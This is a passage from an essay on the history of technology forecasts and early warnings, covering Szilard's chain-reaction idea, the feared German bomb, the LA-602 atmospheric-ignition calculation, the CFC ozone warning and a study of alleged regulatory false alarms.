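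Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968) writes in *Reminiscences* that the idea of a chain reaction came to him while he was crossing Southampton Row. Suppose a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases two neutrons. Those two can split two more nuclei, the next four can split four, and so on. After 80 doublings the number is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The lump of material also has to be big enough to sustain the reaction. Neutrons escape through its surface, and a larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. Szilard worked out this minimum, the "critical mass", in a 1934 patent application.

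The year before Rutherford's speech, Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war of 1956. He took it for fiction at the time. But the novel was how he knew what a working chain reaction would mean, so he assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate, beryllium, looked unstable only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He wanted £2,000 to have someone test all 92 elements, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money. In 1938 Szilard tested indium, which also failed. On 21 December, after five years of believing in the chain reaction, he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.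 In January 1939 he learned that Otto Hahn, in Berlin, had found that uranium nuclei break in two when they absorb neutrons, and on 26 January he sent a telegram cancelling the withdrawal.

### Ten per cent

Szilard realised that the fragments of a uranium nucleus ought to give off neutrons. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge Enrico Fermi to keep the matter secret. Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize the year before for his work with neutrons, replied "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

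Szilard remembered the conversation as the start of a lasting difference between them. Both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They could have disagreed about this even if they agreed on the ten per cent, because Fermi was describing what he expected while Szilard was deciding what to do.

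Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium as a neutron source, and in a single afternoon, on 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons released by uranium fission. Fermi soon detected them in his own experiment. It took longer to establish whether a chain reaction would sustain itself. That spring Szilard and Fermi were both inclined to think that uranium in ordinary water would sustain one, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons. Szilard turned to graphite, and in December 1942 Fermi started the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago.

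*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of AI, uses the story as a parable to argue that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. It expressly rejects the moral that every remote danger deserves worry. But it simplifies what happened. It says Fermi wanted to publish the work and "lost that argument". In Szilard's account, Fermi gave way at first, but after a French team published similar results, he insisted that secrecy had become pointless, and the head of the department sided with him. The Columbia papers on neutrons from uranium appeared in April 1939, and any German physicist could read them. Szilard secured secrecy only for later results.

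### What four failed dismissals can prove

Accounts of mistaken forecasts usually mention Wilbur Wright alongside Rutherford and Fermi. In 1908 Wright told the Aéro-Club de France that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, and Wright said he had distrusted himself as a prophet ever since.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses all three stories in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival. He concludes that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, we should be sceptical of it but should not bet our lives against it. Yudkowsky had used the same cases in an earlier essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He makes the stronger claim that the dismissals contain very little information, because flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were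 a century away and when they were five years away. If experts would say "fifty years" in either case, hearing them say it should not change anyone's estimate.

*Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on GreaterWrong, suggests that Wright could see no way to solve the problem of flight and mistook his own ignorance for evidence that the problem was very hard. Scientists who agree that the future is hard to predict will still state confidently that some technology is more than fifty years away. This is inconsistent, because ignorance ought to widen the range of dates in both directions. A commenter objected that the examples were hand-picked. In 1964, the first moon landing did look a few years off, and it happened five years later. That project needed a great deal of engineering but no undiscovered principle, and people forecast such work much better than they forecast discoveries.

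Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, examined the stories one by one in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). He largely agreed with Ord's and Yudkowsky's conclusions but thought the stories supported them less clearly than the two writers implied.

Ord writes that Szilard had his idea the morning after Rutherford spoke, which makes Rutherford's forecast look absurd, but adds in a footnote that Rutherford's confidence had irritated Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. Aird infers that the discovery was not about to happen anyway, so the error is less surprising. Rutherford may even have been hiding a danger he had seen, in which case he made no error of judgement. Fermi's ten per cent may have been well calibrated. The only record of Wright's remark is his own recollection seven years later, before an audience that would have enjoyed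 it. He may have invented or embellished it, or said it in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. Yudkowsky points out that most people first learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird answers that wartime secrecy explains much of their surprise, and that the British, German and Soviet governments all had nuclear programmes.

Readers objected in the comments. One argued that Rutherford's remark is a better example of unpredictability because he could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would prompt the discovery. If dismissals regularly prompted discoveries, experts would be most wrong about the technologies they dismissed most firmly. Aird accepted part of the point but doubted that the effect was common. Another reader said of Fermi that describing a sound estimate as "remote" misleads listeners as much as a bad estimate does. Fermi had also thought failure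 much more likely than success, which suggests that even he lacked most of the relevant facts. A further complaint was that anyone determined to excuse a failed prediction can find a reason not to count it.

The first two replies are right about Rutherford and Fermi, but they leave open how often experts are wrong, and four deliberately selected stories are not enough to show that.

Suppose experts confidently dismissed a thousand technologies, and each dismissal had an independent 1% chance of being wrong. A writer looking for failures would have about ten to choose from, and the chance of at least four would be about 99%. If half the dismissals were wrong, she would almost certainly find four too. Finding four therefore gives her almost no reason to prefer one error rate to the other. Aird suspects that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell repeat the same few cases because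 they drew on one another. He adds that the repetition may be weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a way to partly correct for cherry-picked examples. If history contains about a hundred really important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important technologies took almost the whole world by surprise. This works as a rough minimum because such a short list limits cherry-picking. But judging an expert's dismissal of a technology requires knowing what share of dismissed technologies arrived anyway. That share is hard to calculate because it depends on counting the correct dismissals too, and hardly anybody remembers those.

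The stories do show that something can be possible even when an expert calls it "impossible". Ord's advice requires little more than that, since even a 1% error rate could matter if the harm would be enormous. But that argument depends mostly on the size of the harm, and the anecdotes add little to it.

### Missing facts and other routes

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the novelist and science writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two ways of wrongly declaring something impossible. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but rejects the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, he reasons correctly from the known facts but makes no allowance for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Rutherford's dismissal was a failure of imagination, because nobody knew of fission until the end of 1938. Fermi's answer fits neither description well, because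 he allowed for a fact he did not have, estimated its probability, and went on to do the experiment.

A forecaster can correct a failure of nerve by following the calculation through. Rutherford could have avoided his error only by limiting his claim to the methods he knew, since more calculation would not have helped. Gwern explains in *Technology Forecasting* that showing that one method fails does not show that the goal is out of reach, because an inventor needs only one method that works. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, pursued several ways of producing the explosive material at once. If three methods each have a 40% chance and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

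The calculation holds only if the methods share no essential step. Every route to the bomb needed fission to release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. If it had released none, having many ways to purify uranium would not have helped. Gwern accepts that a law of nature, or a step with no substitute, can justify confident pessimism. Fermi and Szilard were lucky that they could test this essential step in an afternoon.

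### The German bomb

Physicists had good reason in 1939 to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, was still working in Germany. That July Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner worried that Germany would get the uranium in the Belgian Congo. They drove to Long Island to ask Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians, to help them warn her government. Later evidence also seemed to support the fear of a German bomb. HistoryNet recounts that when commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful for reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

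This fear led Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, into bomb research. In a passage from his memoir reproduced in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he recalls deciding that only a threat to retaliate in kind could stop Germany from using such a bomb. He did not imagine that the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany.

The fear peaked in mid-1942. In June Arthur Compton, who directed the research in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that the Germans were equally clever and had started earlier, and his conclusion also supported the faster American programme he wanted. He was fairly accurate about what the Germans knew, since physicists in both countries had seen much the same possibilities, but wrong about what Germany would decide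 to do with it.

During 1942, while the United States moved from research to production, German officials judged that building a bomb would take an immense effort and was unlikely to succeed in time. The Nuclear Museum notes that German research continued but never grew into an industrial programme. The Germans also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed. Their forecast about themselves was reasonable, but they missed a real danger by assuming that no other country could manage a project too large for Germany.

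Evidence against a German bomb accumulated slowly. British intelligence could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of large factories, and by the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not rule one out while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that Groves had set up to investigate, went first to Italy, where two Italian physicists guessed that a German bomb would take at least a decade, according to the Nuclear Museum. In November 1944 the team found papers in Strasbourg that led its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, to conclude that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one soon. Full confirmation came only with the German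 collapse in the spring of 1945.

Groves was right that failing to see a project does not prove that none exists, but the failure is stronger evidence when the project would be hard to hide. Suppose an analyst starts at 50% and thinks that a full German programme would have a 90% chance of showing some sign. If she sees none, her estimate should fall to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. The growth of the Manhattan Project should have lowered it further, because each new American factory showed how much the Germans would have had to hide. A 9% chance may still justify precautions against such a terrible weapon, but it gives less support to using the bomb on a country that had none.

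Preston (2017) says the Allies built the bomb on the mistaken assumption that Germany was trying to build one. This is fair for the later years but too harsh for 1939 to 1942, when Germany was investigating the possibility and had not yet decided against large-scale production. The warning was a false alarm in the sense used here, because Germany turned away from the bomb for its own reasons, before the raids on the Norwegian plant and without knowing of the American effort. But it was reasonable when Szilard gave it. The later decision to continue the project, when the reason for it had largely gone, was less sound.

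Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, recalls working at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of spying, which he refuted, and forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving with colleagues. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

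No other scientist left on these grounds, although many had joined for the same reason. The most common reason they gave Rotblat for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the bomb and were content to let others decide. This is one man's account, written forty years later, but it shows how a project can continue after its original justification has gone. By 1944 the Manhattan Project had factories and a staff, and the war in the Pacific was still being fought, none of which depended on the German threat.

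The Allies built the first atomic bombs to avoid Hitler being the only one to have them. Other countries might well have built atomic bombs eventually, since the physics was public by 1939. But the weapon existed by August 1945 largely because the Allies feared a German one.

Forecasts about technology can affect their own outcome because the people who hear them can build things. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy provoked Szilard, whose work helped prove it wrong. Germany never built an atomic bomb, but the warning that it might led the United States to build one. A weather forecast can be scored against the weather alone because it doesn't affect the weather, but anyone who scores a forecast about a weapon also has to ask who acted on it and what they would have done otherwise, and the answer is seldom certain.

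### Whether the air would burn

In 1942 Edward Teller told physicists meeting at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Air is mostly nitrogen, and the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air and fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Berkeley meeting and later Los Alamos, thought this serious enough to take a train to Michigan and consult Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates the trip to July 1943, though he is unlikely to have waited a year after the meeting to tell Compton. Hans Bethe, who knew more about fusion than almost anyone, said in 1982 that he had not believed the idea "from the first minute". Nautilus also reports that he found unjustified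 assumptions in Teller's calculation.

Compton later gave the novelist Pearl Buck a more dramatic account. As quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. He reportedly also said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that no meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The threshold is also odd, because with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of some 7,000 deaths.

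The surviving calculation gives no probability. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set it out in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the first test. Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war, and his earlier reasoning was probably similar.

LA-602 compares two rates. Colliding nitrogen nuclei in hot air would release energy. The air would also lose energy, mainly because its electrons radiate when nuclei deflect them, and the radiation escapes through the transparent air around. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses:

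safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained, and burning requires a value below 1

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei reacted whenever they touched and that each reaction released a generous 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, though the margin shrank as the air grew hotter. Near 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, the losses were only around twice the gains (1.6 times in the report's summary, about 2.5 times at one point in its text).

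A factor of two is a thin margin when life on earth is at stake, but no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The reaction products had to give up their energy inside the heated region, which meant heating a sphere of air with a radius of about 57 metres. Heating just the nuclei in that sphere to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, and the first test bomb fissioned little more than a kilogram of plutonium. If a reaction did start, the hot electrons would also lose energy to the light crossing the growing fireball, and this extra loss would stop the reaction.

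British planners had also chosen high values for uncertain quantities when they estimated deaths from bombing, and their figure was ten times too high. The same habit served Konopinski and his colleagues well because they needed to know whether a disaster could happen at all, whereas a hospital planner needs to know roughly how many casualties will come. The physicists could rule out a disaster by showing that the air would not burn even under assumptions worse than the truth.

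That reasoning covers only the process they had modelled, and they acknowledged a "distant" possibility that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. They warned that even a reaction confined to a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the 1991 interview behind Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, however, Bethe called ignition "incredibly impossible" and said that Konopinski's work had settled the question.

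By the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, the fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere had become mostly a joke. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. Groves was annoyed, but decided afterwards that the talk had calmed people's nerves. But when the flash lasted longer than he expected, the chemist James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

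That October, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because at Trinity the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew. Early in 1946, before an underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar worry about the sea. He admitted that he was no expert on nuclei, but doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far outside experience. He was pointing out that reassurances about the test had the same weakness as Rutherford's forecast, since an undiscovered fact could make them wrong.

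Physicists can never fully answer Bridgman's objection, but they have narrowed it. After a radiation physicist revived the fear in 1975, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory worked out what a self-sustaining explosion would require and concluded in 1979 that neither the air nor the oceans could burn. Igniting the oceans would take increasing their deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, about twentyfold and then setting off a bomb of 20 million megatons, some 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

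## CFCs and the ozone layer, with a count of alleged false alarms

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers sold from the early 1930s as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. For more than forty years nobody checked whether CFCs could damage the upper atmosphere, because nobody had thought of a way it might happen. The Los Alamos physicists had checked whether a bomb could ignite the air because Teller had thought of a way. In 1974 two chemists worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone.

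### A safe refrigerant

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are toxic, and ammonia and methyl chloride can also burn. Methyl chloride's smell is so faint that people might not notice a leak, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues looked for a safer refrigerant for General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire. They needed a nontoxic, nonflammable gas with a suitable boiling point, and chose dichlorodifluoromethane (CF₂Cl₂), later sold as Freon-12. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

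CFCs let families keep food cold without keeping a poison in the kitchen. They were safe there because their strong chemical bonds keep them from reacting with lungs, metal or flames. That stability also lets them survive outdoors. Most pollutants leave the lower atmosphere within days or months because rain dissolves them or hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of water, breaks them up, but neither process removes CFCs. Winds mix them through the lower atmosphere, and over years some of the gas rises into the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. Ozone there, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would damage living cells.

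### Where the gas would go

Midgley's team asked whether the gas would harm somebody standing near it, and answered that question well. They did not ask where the gas would go after it leaked. Someone in 1930 who knew nothing about ozone could have asked this and guessed that such a stable gas would stay in the air for a long time.

Inferring a danger from that was much harder. Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight creates the ozone layer only in 1930. Chemists knew that chlorine could break down ozone in the laboratory, but they had no reason to expect chlorine in the stratosphere, and no instrument could have detected CFCs at the concentrations then in the air. The world also made only a few thousand tonnes of CFCs in 1940, mostly for sealed refrigerators. By 1974 it was making more than 800,000 tonnes a year. Much of this went into aerosol cans, which release their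 gas as people use them, so a judgement that was reasonable for refrigerators did not automatically hold for this use.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen histories of hazards, including CFCs, asbestos and radiation, and asks when somebody first gave a credible warning of each. For CFCs its preface gives 1974, though it allows that some people may see earlier clues. The closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they lack a basis for the probabilities, and from ignorance, where they do not know some of the outcomes. CFCs before 1974 were a case of ignorance. The report also separates ignorance among decision-makers, who may not have heard what others know, from ignorance throughout society. Better communication can fix the first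 kind, but it could not have helped with CFCs because nobody yet knew the relevant fact.

The editors still think people could have done better. They point out that CFCs were artificial, persistent and spread everywhere, and that people knew enough about this at the outset to be wary. Any harm would take many years to go away. This is a good argument for monitoring the gas, but a weaker one for having refused it in 1930, when the alternative was a known poison. The editors also drew these warning signs from substances that had done damage. To know how well the signs predict damage, one would need to know how many novel, persistent and widespread substances have done none.

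In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock took a detector he had invented, sensitive enough to measure traces of CFCs, on a voyage from Britain to the Antarctic and back. He found CFC-11 all along the route, in amounts suggesting that most of what manufacturers had ever released was still in the air. Lovelock and two colleagues reported this in *Nature* in 1973 and wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". That was sound as a statement about breathing CFCs, but as a statement about every hazard it was a failure of imagination in Arthur C. Clarke's sense.

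### The chlorine cycle

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements and wanted to know what eventually became of the gas. Mario Molina joined him in 1973 to work on the problem. They looked for anything in the lower atmosphere that would remove CFCs and found nothing important. Higher up, above most of the ozone, the sun's ultraviolet light is energetic enough to split the molecule and free a chlorine atom. For CFC-11 the reaction is:

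CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then meets a free oxygen atom, which sunlight produces at that height, and gives up its own:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the two reactions gives O₃ + O → 2O₂. An ozone molecule and an oxygen atom become ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine atom can start the cycle again. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules, which is why a gas present at less than one part in a billion could matter. Eventually the atom reacts with something else, such as methane, and forms hydrogen chloride, which drifts down and washes out in rain.

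The second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful at about 40 kilometres and scarce lower down. The theory therefore predicted the greatest proportional loss of ozone at about 40 kilometres.

Molina and Rowland published the argument in *Nature* in June 1974. They estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. The long lifetime made it risky to wait for proof. If factories release a gas at a constant rate and its molecules last 100 years on average, which is about right for Freon-12, the share of the eventual concentration reached after t years is:

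1 − e^(−t/100)

The gas in the atmosphere reaches about 10% of its eventual amount after ten years and 39% after fifty. An observer who sees no damage after ten years has therefore seen the effect of only about a tenth of the gas that will accumulate. If releases then stop, half of the accumulated gas will still be there 69 years later.

### Four estimates in eight years

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the theory repeatedly. Its committees estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC releases continued at roughly their then-current rate.

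| Academy report | Projected eventual loss of global ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, within a range of 2% to 20% |
| 1979 | About 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring the reactions. While the 1976 committee was at work, they realised that chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which holds chlorine in a form that does not attack ozone. This lowered the projected loss. In 1977 a laboratory measurement showed that one reaction between hydrogen and nitrogen compounds ran far faster than modellers had assumed. Correcting the rate increased the amount of active chlorine in the models and more than doubled the projected loss. Further corrections lowered it again.

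Regulators acted on the early estimates. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. The European Community asked for a smaller cut in aerosol use and capped CFC production capacity. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting production for all uses, including refrigeration and foam. Manufacturers and their customers formed a lobby to oppose the proposal, and they could cite the falling estimates as a reason to wait. The agency let the proposal lapse. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, but it wound down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. By the middle of the decade, growth in other uses of CFCs had offset most of the fall in aerosol use.

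The estimates had more than doubled in three years and then fallen by about four-fifths in five, which was a reason to expect another large revision, up or down. This made waiting harder to defend than if the estimates had been converging. The 1976 range of 2% to 20% included every later estimate, so the later reports gave little reason for relief to anyone who had taken that range seriously.

This wide range reflected uncertainty about how fast the reactions in the models occurred. It could not properly account for reactions missing from the models, and in 1984 the most important one was still missing.

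### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since measurements began there in the 1950s. At ground-level pressure, all the ozone overhead would have formed a layer about 3 millimetres thick in a typical October of the early years, and about 2 millimetres thick in October 1984. The Academy's latest report had projected a global loss of 2% to 4% over many decades.

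A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also presented low ozone readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but few people noticed. A NASA satellite had measured the loss too, but the software that processed its data flagged such low values as possible errors, and NASA scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. The data then showed that the depleted region covered the whole continent. *Twelve late lessons* calls the British discovery essentially serendipitous because it came from general research begun for another purpose. The European Environment Agency editors do not see this as a reason for confidence in deliberate monitoring. Their concern is reasonable, although the discovery also depended on people who had repeated a dull measurement for nearly thirty years.

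Farman and his colleagues blamed chlorine, but they did not have the right mechanism. The cycle that Molina and Rowland had described could not explain the loss, because most of the loss occurred between about 12 and 20 kilometres, where the free oxygen atoms it needs are scarce. Some scientists suggested that ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others that solar activity had produced extra nitrogen compounds.

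In 1986 Susan Solomon and three colleagues, one of them Rowland, proposed that the missing step took place on the surfaces of cloud particles. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica. The air becomes so cold, below about −78°C, that thin clouds form even in the dry stratosphere. By then most of the chlorine is in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. The two hardly react as gases, but on cloud particles they react quickly:

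HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen that would otherwise tie the chlorine up again. The molecular chlorine builds up through the dark winter, and the returning sun splits it into atoms. These attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide, as in the 1974 theory. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina showed how the cycle could then continue without free oxygen atoms. Two chlorine monoxide molecules join, and sunlight breaks up the pair:

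ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

The net reaction is 2O₃ → 3O₂, and the cycle can destroy nearly all the ozone at some heights within weeks. Chlorine nitrate, whose discovery had made the problem look smaller in 1976, turned out to be one of the two compounds that together produced the ozone hole.

Chemists had seen these compounds react on the walls of laboratory vessels, and satellites had observed the polar clouds, but modellers had treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases and left surfaces out. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, and later measurements found the loss they had expected at about 40 kilometres. But the worst damage occurred elsewhere, far sooner and through other reactions.

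The models underestimated the ozone loss, but they could have overestimated it if a missing reaction had protected the ozone, as chlorine nitrate at first seemed to do. Someone who admitted in 1984 that the models were incomplete therefore had reason to take both a negligible loss and a very large one more seriously than the predicted range of 2% to 4% suggested.

### The treaty and the recovery

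Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately not based their case on the hole. They relied on the general theory of how chlorine destroys ozone, and they agreed to review the limits regularly as the science changed.

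Measurements from aircraft flying through the hole at the time showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. This was strong evidence for the chlorine explanation, and the scientists announced it two weeks after the treaty. In March 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Governments tightened the limits in 1990 and again in 1992, and industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

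Nobody can now check the Academy's projections against what happened, because they were based on continued releases. The nearest substitute is a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues, in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year and about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The growth rate is an assumption, and people would surely have responded to a visible disaster before then. But even with much slower growth, the warning would not have been a false alarm.

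The chlorine is leaving slowly because of its long lifetime. Citing the official 2022 assessment, WMO says that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to current policies. The executive summary of that assessment's replacement, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

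The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. It reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September because the polar vortex was unusually large, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Newman estimates in the article that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The same article puts recovery of the hole in the 2070s, a little later than the date given in 2022, without giving a source. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the larger loss to the weather and says that the long-term recovery remains on track.

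In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) used a method from climate research to separate the recovery from natural variation. They worked out the pattern of change, by month and altitude, that declining chlorine should produce, and found it in the measurements. Natural variation alone was unlikely to have produced a signal that strong.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

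The ozone warning was sound, but one sound warning is not enough to judge how much to trust the next. Some critics of regulation had listed ozone depletion as a false alarm. It is among the 88 alleged false alarms reviewed in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators may act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. The review was meant to test the common complaint that this principle leads to many rules against risks that are trivial or do not exist.

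Hansen and Tickner collected alleged false alarms for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* (2013). The agency had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution while preparing the first volume, but received none that it thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "false alarms", "health scares" and "over-regulation", followed up references, and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four books by people who criticised or studied such scares.

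A case counted as a regulatory false positive if an authority had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the regulated activity did not pose that risk. Judgments of the evidence relied first on international scientific panels, then on national bodies, and on journal articles if neither had reviewed the question. The table gives the number of listed cases in each category.

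| Category | Cases | Reason for the label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No authority acted on the alarm | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critic ignored other harms from the same source | Nuclear power |
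| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Met both conditions | Saccharin |

The swine flu programme of 1976 was the most serious of the four accepted cases. In January a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918. The outbreak also fitted several theories of the time, including one that major epidemics came every eleven years and another that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases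 and six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among the vaccinated.

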